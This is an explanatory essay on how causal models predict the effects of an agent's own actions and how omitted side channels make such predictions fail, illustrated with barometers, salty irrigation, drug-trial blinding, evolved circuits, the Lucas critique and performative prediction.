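# Causal Models of an Agent's Own Actions and the Side Channels They Leave Out

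## What does a causal model say will happen when an agent acts?

A causal model describes mathematically which quantities in a system determine the values of which others, and by what rule. Statisticians, economists, epidemiologists, philosophers and computer scientists all use such models because correlations alone don't show what would happen if someone intervened. The approach grew out of the statistics of the 1920s, especially the work of the American biologist Sewall Wright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) names two later books as particularly influential, one by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and one by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call the field "the science of understanding the consequences of interventions".

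An agent is anything that chooses between actions based on what it expects them to cause, such as a person or a robot. It can plan with a causal model by trying each available action in the model, calculating how probable each outcome would be, and taking the action whose outcomes it values most on average. This works if the change the agent makes in the model matches what its action does in the world. The match can be poor when the action, or the process of deciding on it, affects the outcome by a route that the model leaves out. A relationship that was real and correctly measured can then fail when the agent relies on it.

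### Variables, arrows and mechanisms

A variable stands for anything that can take more than one value, such as whether a window is broken or how much a person earns. In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first is a direct cause of the second. A variable's direct causes are called its parents, and its mechanism is the rule that determines its value from theirs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses a gas grill as a small example. Two of its equations are:

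Flame = Gas level × Igniter

Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

If nobody presses the igniter, the igniter and the flame both have the value 0, whatever the gas setting. If someone presses the igniter with the gas on high and meat on the grill, the meat comes out well done. In the model's graph, an arrow runs from each variable on the right side of an equation to the variable on the left. The graph contains less information than the equations because it shows that the flame depends on the gas but not how.

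The model also leaves a lot out. A flame needs oxygen, but the model has no variable for oxygen, and its equations hold only if there is enough. Every causal model relies on assumptions like this. They cause no problems as long as nothing, including the agent, makes them false.

The philosopher James Woodward defined the arrows precisely in 2003, and the philosopher Frederick Eberhardt quotes his definition. One variable is a direct cause of another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second, or its probability, while further interventions hold every other variable in the model fixed. The term "intervention" is defined below.

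Mechanisms need not be certain. A probabilistic mechanism gives the probability of each value of a variable for every combination of values of its parents. If the graph omits no common cause of any two of its variables, the probability of a complete state of the system is a product with one term per variable:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The upright bar means "given".

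A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) gives an example in which the students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades. Telling a struggling student to work less would be bad advice, because aptitude causes both the short hours and the high grades. Records on more students would not help, since they would only measure the same misleading correlation more precisely. Lange and Kording point out that one needs either expert knowledge of which causal models are plausible or a different kind of data, such as data from interventions.

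### Seeing a low reading and forcing one

The standard example of a confounder is atmospheric pressure. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, describes a region where changes in pressure move the needle of a barometer and also bring storms, while the needle has no effect on the weather. The graph has two arrows, A → B and A → S, where A is the pressure, B is the barometer reading and S is a storm.

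Some invented numbers make the point exact. Pressure is low with probability 0.3. The barometer reads low with probability 0.95 when the pressure is low and 0.05 when it is not. A storm follows with probability 0.8 under low pressure and 0.1 otherwise. Before anybody looks at the barometer, the chance of a storm is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

Now somebody looks, and the needle is low. Low readings turn up with probability 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32, and 0.285 of that comes from days on which the pressure really is low. So the pressure is low with probability 0.285 / 0.32, or about 0.89, and the chance of a storm rises to

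0.89 × 0.8 + 0.11 × 0.1 ≈ 0.72

Suppose instead that somebody takes hold of the needle and pushes it down. Pearl's notation for this is do(B = low). In general, do(X = x) removes the mechanism of X from the model, puts the fixed value x in its place and leaves every other mechanism as it was. *Directed Information* (2026) describes the operation as decoupling X from its original causes. In the graph, the arrows into X disappear and the arrows out of it stay. In the product, only the term for X changes:

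Before: P(A, B, S) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(S | A)

After do(B = low): P(A, B, S) = P(A) × [1 if B is low, 0 if not] × P(S | A)

The needle's position now carries no information about the pressure, so the probability of low pressure returns to 0.3 and the probability of a storm to 0.31.

| What happens to the barometer | Chance of a storm |
|---|---|
| Nobody looks at it | 0.31 |
| Somebody sees a low reading | 0.72 |
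| Somebody sees a high reading | 0.12 |
| Somebody forces the needle low | 0.31 |
| Somebody forces the needle high | 0.31 |

Suppose an agent wants to avoid storms. If it mistook the second and third rows for the effects of moving the needle, it would fix the needle at the high end and expect dry weather. With the right graph, it would use the last two rows and leave the barometer alone.

The correlations alone could not have identified the right graph, though. The graph B → A → S, in which the needle affects the pressure and the pressure affects the storms, fits the same observations exactly. On that graph, forcing the needle low would raise the chance of a storm to 0.72. The two graphs differ only in what they predict when somebody acts, so choosing between them here takes either an experiment or some knowledge of barometers.

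So a correlation that looks dependable to someone who only watches disappears once somebody moves the needle. The correct model predicts this, giving the figure of 0.31 in advance. Problems arise when the agent's model predicts that a relationship will survive the action and it does not.

### Modularity

The barometer calculation assumed that the terms for A and S stayed the same when the term for B changed. Modularity is the assumption that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. Pearl builds it in from the start. Woodward explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* that each of Pearl's equations represents an "autonomous" mechanism, a term from econometrics that means roughly that one can disrupt it without disrupting any of the others.

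Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl proved in *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks* that defining causal networks by modularity is equivalent to the standard definition, which uses the product with a term replaced. An agent that plans with do(X = x) therefore assumes modularity, even if only implicitly.

If the agent has learned each mechanism by watching, modularity lets it work out the effect of an action that nobody has tried yet, because only one term in the product is new. Without modularity, it would have to relearn the system for every action.

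Philosophers disagree about whether all causal systems are modular. Nancy Cartwright lists Pearl, Woodward and the economic methodologist Kevin Hoover among those who think they are, and she argues against them that there can be causality without modularity. Modularity might fail if two mechanisms share a physical part, because anyone who alters that part to change one mechanism will also change the other. An agent only needs to know whether modularity holds for the mechanisms it is about to interfere with, given the means it will use.

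### Woodward's four conditions

The do-operator applies to a model, not to a physical barometer. To lower a barometer's reading, a person might push the needle with a finger, hold a magnet to it, or seal the instrument in a box and pump out the air. The expression do(B = low) does not distinguish between these actions. Nor does it imply that anything in the world could bring about so clean a change, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulability observes. Mathematical work can avoid the problem by assumption. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) grants that a single variable may admit several distinct interventions, such as setting its value or shifting its average, but assumes for simplicity that each variable has just one. An agent cannot settle the matter by assumption, because which intervention its action matches, if any, depends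 on the facts.

Woodward's approach is to treat whatever does the changing as a cause in its own right, here called I, and to set out what must be true of I before a change in X can reveal whether X affects Y. He has worded and numbered the conditions differently in different places. In substance they are these:

1. I causes X.
2. I overrides the other causes of X, so that the value of X depends on I alone.
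3. I reaches Y, if it reaches Y at all, only through X.
4. I is independent of the other causes of Y, meaning those that do not lie on the route from I through X to Y.

For the barometer, Woodward meets all four conditions with a nail and a random number generator that has no causal connection with the pressure. The generator outputs "high" or "low", and the experimenter moves the dial to that position and nails it in place. After enough repetitions, the correlation between readings and storms should disappear. A randomised drug trial works the same way, with a coin flip used to decide who takes the drug.

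Partial control of X violates the second condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal models describes researchers who want to know whether a higher income keeps parolees from reoffending, and who give some of them regular cash payments. The payments raise income, but savings, job training and help from relatives still affect it. Researchers can learn a good deal from this kind of "soft" intervention, but it does not set income to a chosen value, so do(income = x) misdescribes it.

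Under the fourth condition, I can still correlate with some causes of Y. If a drug cures a disease by killing a bacterium, giving the drug will correlate with the bacterium's death, which is itself a cause of recovery. Woodward allows this because the bacterium's death lies on the route from the drug to the cure. He rules out cases such as a treatment group that started out healthier than the control group.

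None of the conditions refers to people, so a natural event with the right causal features can count as an intervention. A free human act that lacks those features doesn't count. Woodward imagines an experimenter who checks the atmospheric pressure and then freely decides to set the dial to match. The readings still correlate with storms, although the dial doesn't affect the weather. There is a separate dispute about whether an agent's choices, which always have causes of some kind, can be independent in the way the fourth condition requires.

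### Side channels

Placebo effects in medical research violate the third condition, that I reaches Y only through X. In Woodward's example, patients find out that they are in the treatment group, become more hopeful and recover more often, although the drug itself does nothing for them. The experimenter's act of giving the drug caused recoveries by making patients more hopeful, so it would be wrong to credit the drug.

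Heckerman and Shachter give an example closer to planning in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*. Let w be whether a person considers himself wealthy and h whether he considers himself happy. Suppose that an agent wants the person to be happy, and that its model correctly contains the arrow w → h. The agent gives him a large sum of stolen money and tells him it is stolen. If he does not care how he becomes wealthy, the gift affects h only through w. A more typical person would mind, so the gift would also affect h directly. The agent predicts his happiness using P(h | w), which it expects to be the same after the gift as before. The correct probability is P(h | w, the gift of stolen money), which may be a good deal lower.

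The direct route from the gift to happiness is a side channel. A side channel is a causal route that an agent's model omits, leading from the agent's action or its process of choosing to a variable it cares about. The gift's direct route violates Woodward's third condition. The experimenter who matches the dial to the pressure has not opened a side channel, because nothing he does affects the storm. Instead, a confounder links his act to the weather, which violates the fourth condition.

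Whether an act has a side channel depends on the agent's model and on what the agent wants. If the agent's graph already had an arrow from the gift to happiness, the agent would foresee the disappointment and could look for honest money. In the grill example, the encyclopedia's suggested intervention on the flame is to pour kerosene into the grill and light it with a match. This may be clean enough for a cook who cares only how well done the meat is. But kerosene can also affect the flavour, regardless of how high the flame is, so the same act has a side channel for a cook who means to eat the meat and whose model has no arrow from fuel to taste.

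The process of choosing belongs in the definition because Woodward's 2000 version applies the third condition to the causes of I as well as to I itself, so those causes must also change Y only through X. Whatever leads an agent to act is one of those causes. If other people can watch an agent deliberate and respond to what they see, the deliberation may affect Y through their responses, even if the action itself changes Y only through X.

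Heckerman and Shachter use the stolen money example to criticize Pearl, who treats the clean or "atomic" intervention as a basic notion. They argue that one must know whether the gift directly causes happiness before one can know whether it is an atomic intervention on wealth. Woodward accepts that his notion of an intervention is thoroughly causal, but he denies that it is viciously circular, since one can check the conditions on I without already knowing whether X affects Y. That seems a fair reply for an experimenter, who is trying to find out about X and Y and can take precautions over I. It is less useful for an agent that already has the arrow from X to Y right, because that agent lacks a fact about its own action that even an accurate model of wealth and happiness does not contain.

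## How does an effect outside the model make an action fail?

A side channel can turn an expected gain into a loss even when the agent's model is right about everything it contains. Suppose a farmer has years of records on soil moisture, X, and crop yield, Y, each measured as a difference from its usual level. Rain makes the moisture vary, and the records fit

Y = 2X + N

where N is random noise that averages zero and has no connection with X. The relationship is causal: each extra unit of moisture really does add two units of yield on average. The farmer's model is the single arrow X → Y.

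In a dry season the farmer pumps up groundwater to set X to a chosen value a. The groundwater is salty, which the farmer doesn't know, and the salt costs three units of yield for every unit of moisture the pump adds. So the action sets X to a and also adds −3a to Y:

Expected from do(X = a): Y = 2a on average

What happens: Y = 2a − 3a = −a on average

The farmer expects a gain of 2 for each unit and gets a loss of 1.

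| Moisture added (a) | Expected change in yield | Actual change | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −1 | 3 |
| 5 | +10 | −5 | 15 |
| 10 | +20 | −10 | 30 |

If the pump can deliver anything from 0 to 10 units, the farmer will choose 10, because the model predicts the highest yield there. This is the worst choice available, because the model's error grows with the size of the action.

The water helped the crop as much as before, raising the yield by 2, but pumping lowered the yield by 3 through a route the model leaves out. Its total effect on yield, over all routes, was 2 − 3 = −1. Unlike do(X = a), pumping also changed the mechanism of Y, to Y = 2X − 3a + N. It is debatable whether the bad harvest refutes the model, since *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) points out that a model makes no clear predictions about actions until someone specifies which action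 corresponds to which intervention.

### Why more passive data would not help

Passive data are observations made while the agent was not acting on the system. The farmer's records are all of this kind, because the pump was never on. Let I be the amount of pumping and c its direct effect on yield, so that the full mechanism is

Y = 2X + cI + N

In every row of the records I = 0, so cI = 0 whatever c may be. The values c = −3, c = 0 and c = 7 all give exactly the same probability to any set of records the farmer could have collected. By Bayes' rule,

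P(c | records) = P(records | c) × P(c) / P(records) = P(c)

Reading the records should therefore not change the farmer's opinion about c, however many rows there are, assuming that opinion was not already tied to one about the slope. More records do narrow the estimate of the slope towards 2, which makes the farmer more confident in a wrong forecast.

The standard definition of an intervention also relies on an assumption that passive data can't test. In *Interventions and Causal Inference*, Eberhardt and Scheines represent an intervention as an extra variable that is either on or off. While it is off, the system behaves as it does in passive data. They require this variable to be a direct cause of "X and only X", where X is the intervention's target. Any direct effect on other variables would appear only when the intervention is on, and passive data contain no such cases.

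This differs from the barometer problem, where two graphs fitted the same observations. Murphy explains in *Active Learning of Causal Bayes Net Structure* that, more generally, even infinite data cannot separate models that imply the same pattern of correlations unless some of the data come from interventions. An experiment on X would resolve that ambiguity, but it reveals a side channel only if the experimenter acts by the same means as the agent. An agronomist who varied the moisture with clean rainwater would find a slope of 2 and confirm the farmer's model. The farmer needs results from this pump and this well. With those results, the farmer can estimate the missing effect, and *Exact Bayesian structure learning from uncertain interventions* (2007) gives one method for learning which variables an intervention affected.

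### Fat hands and the exclusion restriction

A fat-hand intervention is an action that is meant to set one variable but directly changes others too. The name suggests a hand too broad to press one key without pressing the next. For example, pumping salty water into soil to change its moisture also changes its salt content.

Eberhardt and Scheines study how many experiments it takes to discover an unknown causal graph. With N variables, no unmeasured common causes and one variable randomised at a time, N − 1 experiments are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. In a footnote, they set aside "fat hand" interventions, which move two variables together, noting that with such interventions this and their other results do not hold in general and the discovery procedure would need adapting. Setting them aside is reasonable when proving a theorem, but an agent that models its actions as the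 theorem's interventions also assumes that no single action moves two variables together.

Some interventions are unavoidably fat-handed. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2024), in *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions*, give the example of the hours a person spends in a day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else. These must add up to 24, so nobody can add an hour of exercise without taking an hour from something else. A forecast of the benefits of exercise that assumes sleep stays the same will be wrong for someone who gets up earlier to run. Similarly, an action that changes a whole also changes some of its parts. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) uses fat-handed interventions to explain how a whole and its parts are related without supposing that changes at one level cause changes at the other.

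A fat hand opens a side channel only if the model omits the extra effect and that effect reaches something the agent cares about.

Statisticians and economists call the assumption that rules out the extra route the exclusion restriction. Write Y(x, i) for the yield that would result if moisture were x and pumping were i. The restriction is that, for every level of moisture,

Y(x, i) = Y(x, i′) for any two amounts of pumping i and i′

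Once moisture is fixed, how much of it came from the pump makes no further difference. In the farm equation, this means c = 0. This is Woodward's third condition, that I affects Y only through X, in different notation.

Economists rely on the restriction when they cannot set X themselves but can find something that shifts it, which they call an instrument. They divide the instrument's effect on Y by its effect on X and take the answer as the effect of X on Y. Suppose an economist who has never seen the farmer's records treats the pump as an instrument. One unit of pumping raises moisture by 1 and changes yield by 2 + c, so the estimate is

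(2 + c) / 1 = 2 − 3 = −1

The economist would wrongly conclude that moisture harms crops, despite having measured the effect of pumping correctly. The farmer was right about moisture but wrong about pumping. Both assumed that c was zero, so each was off by 3. The economist couldn't discover the mistake from the pumping data alone, because salt and moisture always rose together.

### Closing a side channel in a drug trial

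In Woodward's placebo example, patients recovered more often because they knew they were in the treatment group. A patient's expectations may affect how she feels, how she looks after herself or what she reports. Medical researchers have a standard way to block this side channel.

Random assignment doesn't close this route. It deals with confounders, including those nobody has thought of, but it doesn't control what happens after patients learn whether they got the drug.

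Researchers use blinding to keep people's knowledge of who got the drug from affecting a trial's results. They give the comparison group a placebo, a pill that looks the same but contains no drug, and don't tell patients which pill they have. In a double-blind trial, they also don't tell the staff who treat and assess the patients, since a doctor who knows might give one group more attention or score its progress more generously.

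To see what blinding changes, suppose the drug itself adds 3 points to a patient's recovery score. The patient's belief adds another 4 points if they are certain they are on the drug, 2 if they think the chances are even, and none if they are certain they are not.

| | Drug group | Comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients know their group | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Patients do not know | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 3 |

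Blinding removes the arrow from assignment to expectation but leaves the arrow from expectation to recovery. Expectations still help patients in the blinded trial, but they help both groups equally, so their effect cancels out when the groups are compared.

Blinding can fail if the drug has side effects, such as a dry mouth, that let patients guess their group. Any effect of that guess results from taking the drug, so the exclusion restriction is satisfied as long as X stands for taking the drug. The trial would still mislead a researcher who wanted to know only what the drug's chemistry does to the disease.

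A doctor who prescribes the drug treats patients who know what they are taking, so if she plans with the trial's figure of 3, she may see an improvement nearer 7. The side channel helps her, and she has no reason to close it. The harm to a plan comes from misjudging the total effect, which an agent can overestimate or underestimate.

Randomisation works even when nobody has listed the confounders, but experimenters have no equally general procedure for closing side channels that nobody has thought of. Blinding works only because somebody had realised that expectations could affect the results.

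### Planning and searching

The farmer is a planner, who uses a model to predict the result of each action and takes the one with the best prediction. A search instead tries actions in the world, measures the results and keeps whatever scores well. The two methods can handle the same side channel in completely different ways.

A search that uses no model of the farm starts at a = 0 and tries a small step each way. Adding a unit of moisture gives an average yield of −1. If the farmer can also drain the field, and draining removes salt at the same rate as pumping adds it, removing a unit gives +1. The search therefore moves down and repeats this until it reaches the limit of the drains at a = −10, where yield is up by 10, although the farmer's model predicts a loss of 20 there.

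The search has benefited from the salt without having a variable for it. It contains neither the 2 nor the −3, because it needed only the total effect, which its trials measured. Lange and Kording similarly observe that adaptive behaviour can emerge without an explicit internal model in model-free reinforcement learning, where a machine learns from rewards which actions to take.

Searching by trial requires somebody to carry out the trials, including the bad ones, and the result holds only for conditions like those of the trials. If the farmer dug a new well with clean water, the search would have to begin again, whereas a planner who knew about the salt would only have to change one number.

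### Cells that mattered without being connected

Engineers have run searches of this kind on physical electronics, and some of the resulting circuits depended on routes that no diagram showed. The best-known case is an experiment that Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex presented in 1996. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment, which used a field-programmable gate array, a chip of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can reset. Thompson used a corner of 10 × 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure.

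The circuit had to tell 1 kHz and 10 kHz square waves apart, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made the task trivial, but Thompson supplied none and allowed no components outside the chip. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, and the periods of the two waves were about 100,000 times longer.

The search used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. For each string, the computer configured the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output. The score was roughly the difference between the average voltages for the two tones. The program carried the best string into the next generation unchanged and made the other 49 by recombining and mutating strings, favouring parents with higher scores. At five seconds a test, 5,000 generations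 took two to three weeks. No string in the first generation could do the task. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared at about generation 4,100.

Thompson then worked out which parts the final circuit needed. He traced every path by which a cell could affect the output, through wires and other cells, which left only about half of the cells and wires. Separately, a program clamped randomly chosen cells, fixing each one's output at 0 or 1, and kept each clamp that did not hurt performance. Clamping some cells did damage too small for the program to detect, but the damage added up over several clamps, so Thompson checked those cells by watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a time.

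A core of 32 cells remained. Some of them had no connected path to the output. Clamping one of these in the top-left corner did slight damage, adding stray pulses or a short delay. Clamping another, at the bottom right, degraded the circuit severely, although none of its neighbours used the result of its logic function as an input. (Two working connections also passed through that cell, but the clamp fixed only the logic function.)

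If the wiring diagram is treated as a causal graph, clamping an unconnected cell should not affect the output. It did, so the clamp must have acted by a route that the diagram omits. Thompson did not establish the route, but he suggested the shared power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring components.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia imagine a box with a row of meters and a row of knobs, and ask how anyone could tell whether a given knob acts on only one meter. They suggest that knowing the internal wiring would, in the best case, settle the question, but they doubt that causal reasoning should have to depend on inspecting hardware. Thompson's chip also gives a reason to doubt that knowing the wiring is enough, because he had the complete configuration and still could not tell from it everything that affected the output.

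Ordinary circuits on the same chip behave as their diagrams predict, and Thompson explains why. No human designer could solve the equations for every interaction between every piece of metal and silicon, so designers break a system into parts and restrict how the parts can interact. They can then understand each part separately. In effect, they build in modularity. The genetic algorithm followed none of their rules, so the simple description that depends on them no longer held.

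The circuit also depended somewhat on its surroundings. It worked perfectly over the 10°C range it had been exposed to during the search, but its output began to flicker when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. An agent's own computing also gives off heat, which could affect hardware like this. When Thompson loaded the final population onto a different region of the same chip, the previous best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score, but another member of the population was within 0.1 per cent of perfect. A hundred more generations restored perfect performance.

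### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

Thompson's circuit did the job he wanted, but in another experiment some circuits earned high scores without doing the job. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Paul Layzell's attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. Oscillators normally use capacitors for timing, but Layzell provided none. He gave the search ten transistors plugged into a board of programmable switches that could connect them in any combination.

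Transistors wired up at random almost never oscillate, and when Layzell rewarded only oscillation the search had nothing to build on. So he also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was just noise. For an output with average frequency f above 60 Hz, the score was

strength + k × (lowest frequency ÷ highest frequency) × (target − |target − f|)

where k is a constant. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket is largest when f equals the target. At 60 Hz or below, only strength counted. He chose that cut-off because British mains electricity hums at 50 Hz, and he did not want to mistake the hum for oscillation. He had foreseen one way in which a signal from the room could earn a good score, and had closed it.

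Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but on an oscilloscope their signals were weak and their frequency jumped about. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The signals were steady enough during each 2-millisecond test to earn a good score. Copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, connected to an open switch, which had an extremely high resistance. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage also rose when someone brought a hand close.

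Even some of the genuine oscillators depended on conditions in the room. One kind stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Layzell could restart it by reloading it, with the iron on or off, but only if he set the switches in the original order.

A search inside a computer simulation could not have found any of this. Bird and Layzell argue that whoever writes a simulation must decide beforehand which influences can reach the circuit, and will include only those that seem relevant. When they simulated one of the successful oscillators, with all the stray capacitance they expected the hardware to have, it did not oscillate. A planner has the same limitation, because a person or earlier learning has already restricted what is in the model where it tries out its actions.

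They had more success simulating a circuit from earlier experiments that worked only while Layzell was measuring it. The circuit failed when he unplugged the oscilloscope, which had been giving the current a path to 0 volts. When they added a resistance to the simulation to represent the oscilloscope, the simulated circuit worked too.

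## What happens when the system responds to being acted on?

Some systems respond to being acted on. Firms change their plans when they learn what a government intends, borrowers default more often when a bank raises their interest rate, and a thermostat turns the heating down when someone lights a fire. Acting on such a system may change the relationships an agent measured beforehand. Salty groundwater, by contrast, harms a crop in the same way whoever pumps it and whatever they expect.

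Sometimes the model is only missing an arrow from the action. Adding the arrow makes its predictions correct again, and the other mechanisms haven't changed. In other cases, the agent can't replace one mechanism without changing others, so modularity fails and the agent has much more to relearn. Which case applies can depend on the variables the agent included in its model.

### Autonomy

Economists met the problem early, because they had to advise governments using mostly passive data. In 1944 the economist Trygve Haavelmo illustrated it with a car. Somebody who tests a car on a flat, dry road can accurately measure how its top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal, and can then use the result to drive at a chosen speed. But the relationship depends on the road and on every working part of the car, so it may stop holding if any of them changes. Haavelmo said that such a relationship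 has little autonomy. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have much more, because they describe how some parts of the car behave regardless of what happens in the others.

Autonomy is a matter of degree. Haavelmo imagined all the structures that the economy might conceivably have, with some measure of the size or importance of any subset of them. A relationship is more autonomous the larger the subset in which it holds. Modularity requires one kind of autonomy, because each mechanism must still hold when an agent replaces another mechanism.

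Haavelmo also separated autonomy from persistence. A relationship with little autonomy can hold for decades if none of the changes that would break it occur. A long, unbroken record is therefore weak evidence about what will happen when an agent does something new, because the agent's action may be the first such change.

### Policies that people anticipate

In the 1970s economists were debating the Phillips curve, a pattern in past data in which unemployment was low when inflation was high. Most large forecasting models implied that a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting permanently higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that these models could not support any such conclusion. His argument became known as the Lucas critique.

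Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, follows

Unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

so that each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. Suppose also that inflation has varied at random around 2% for years, and that people have always expected 2%. The records then fit

Unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

A government that treats this second equation as a mechanism will predict that raising inflation from 2% to 5% will cut unemployment from 5% to 3.5% for as long as inflation stays at 5%.

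| Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 5% |
| 5% | 2% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 5% | 6.5% |

The prediction is correct at first, and unemployment falls by 1.5 points while people still expect 2% inflation. Once they expect 5%, unemployment rises back to where it started. To hold unemployment at 3.5%, the government would have to keep inflation three points above whatever people expected. If people expected each year's inflation to match the previous year's, it would have to be 5%, then 8%, then 11%. Going back to 2% inflation raises unemployment to 6.5% for a time, because people still expect 5%.

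Lucas explained why surprises matter in the first place. In his model, each supplier sees the price in its own market but can't tell at once whether prices are rising everywhere. A rise in its own price relative to others is a reason to produce more, while a general rise is not. The supplier has to guess how much of the change is relative, and the best guess attributes to relative prices a share

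w = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

of any unexpected change, where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of the general price level. Output responds to a surprise in proportion to w. If τ² and σ² are both 1, then w is one half. If the government springs so many surprises that σ² rises to 3, w falls to a quarter. Assuming that unemployment moves in step with output, the 0.5 in the equation above would fall to 0.25. So an equation that includes expected inflation can still fail, because the response to a surprise depends on how common surprises are.

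The errors can be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much investment tax credits increase firms' equipment purchases, assuming that firms regard each credit as permanent. But governments often use these credits temporarily, and a firm that expects a credit to end has a reason to buy sooner. Lucas calculated the effect of switching on a credit that is usually off for five years and then on for one. With a cost of capital of 14% a year and depreciation of 15%, the effect was about 4.5 times as large as Hall and Jorgenson's assumption implied. He noted that the ratio would probably be smaller if firms adjusted more slowly. Even so, the effect of setting today's credit rate depends on the rule that firms believe the government is following, so a model whose only policy variable is that rate can't predict the effect.

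In the Phillips curve example, the break occurs because the government's model leaves out a side channel: the policy affects expected inflation, which affects unemployment. If the graph includes expected inflation and an arrow to it from the policy, the first equation holds before and after the change. Representing the shift in w requires another arrow, from the variability of policy to the strength of the response.

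Modularity fails when a model's mechanisms are the decision rules that people follow, such as how much a household consumes at a given income, because a new policy changes many of those rules at once. Lucas hoped that modularity would hold for whatever produces the rules, such as people's aims and how they form expectations. He proposed estimating how the parameters of behaviour depend on the policy rule. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* describes one way to do this with existing models, by letting expectations respond to each policy under study.

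This repair works only if people know the rule. Lucas thought that no conceivable model could forecast the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions, because nobody could say how people would interpret them. The repair may also be incomplete. Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* reports an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that Lucas's strategy is subject to his own critique, and proposes that economists also model how policy is chosen. If the government's choice of rule has causes that people can observe, they may anticipate a change of rule just as they anticipate a change in inflation.

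Lucas accepted that the big models forecast well over a few quarters. He attributed this partly to forecasters re-estimating their equations and adjusting them for recent errors. This keeps forecasts close to events, but it does not show what a different policy would do.

### Predictions that change what they predict

People who use machine learning do something similar when they retrain a model on newer data because its predictions have drifted. Sometimes the predictions caused the drift. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

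Suppose that in one group of borrowers the default rate averages 10 per cent plus half the bank's published forecast. The bank first forecasts 0 per cent, then each year forecasts the rate it has just observed.

| Forecast | Resulting default rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 15 | 17.5 |
| 17.5 | 18.75 |
| 20 | 20 |

Every forecast below 20 turns out too low, but each retraining halves the distance to 20. At 20 the forecast produces the default rate it predicts, so retraining no longer changes it.

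Perdomo and colleagues describe such cases with a map D. If θ stands for the model that somebody deploys, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying it. Let ℓ(Z; θ) be the loss, a penalty for how badly model θ predicts case Z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, where each model is evaluated on the data it produces. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one produces. Retraining can settle only at a stable model.

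It does settle, from any starting point, if

ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change. If the bank uses squared error as its loss, γ and β are both 2, so the condition requires that a one-point change in the forecast move the default rate by less than one point. In the example, the default rate moves by half a point.

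Retraining can fail when the response is stronger. If the outcome averages 10 plus 1.5 times the forecast, successive forecasts are 0, 10, 25 and 47.5, and they keep growing. If it averages 10 minus the forecast, the forecasts alternate between 0 and 10 forever, although a forecast of 5 would be exactly right. Perdomo and colleagues also give a case with no stable model, in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. A road could behave like this if every driver avoided it whenever the forecast was for heavy traffic.

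The stable forecast of 20 is also the optimal one for the bank, assuming that the forecast changes only the average default rate and not how widely results scatter around it. In a coin-tossing example from the same paper, the stable and optimal forecasts differ. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of heads is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is about 72.2%, which is also the true chance once somebody publishes it. The optimal forecast is 75%, although publishing it raises the true chance only to 72.5%. Its average squared error is 0.2000, against 0.2006 for the stable forecast, because it pushes the coin further from even odds and so makes the toss easier to predict.

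Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two kinds of model are close to each other when the data respond only weakly to the forecast and the loss is well behaved. But both kinds are judged by accuracy. A bank that cares about its borrowers, or about getting its money back, has reason to dislike the forecast of 20 even though it is perfectly accurate, because twice as many people default under it as under a forecast of 0.

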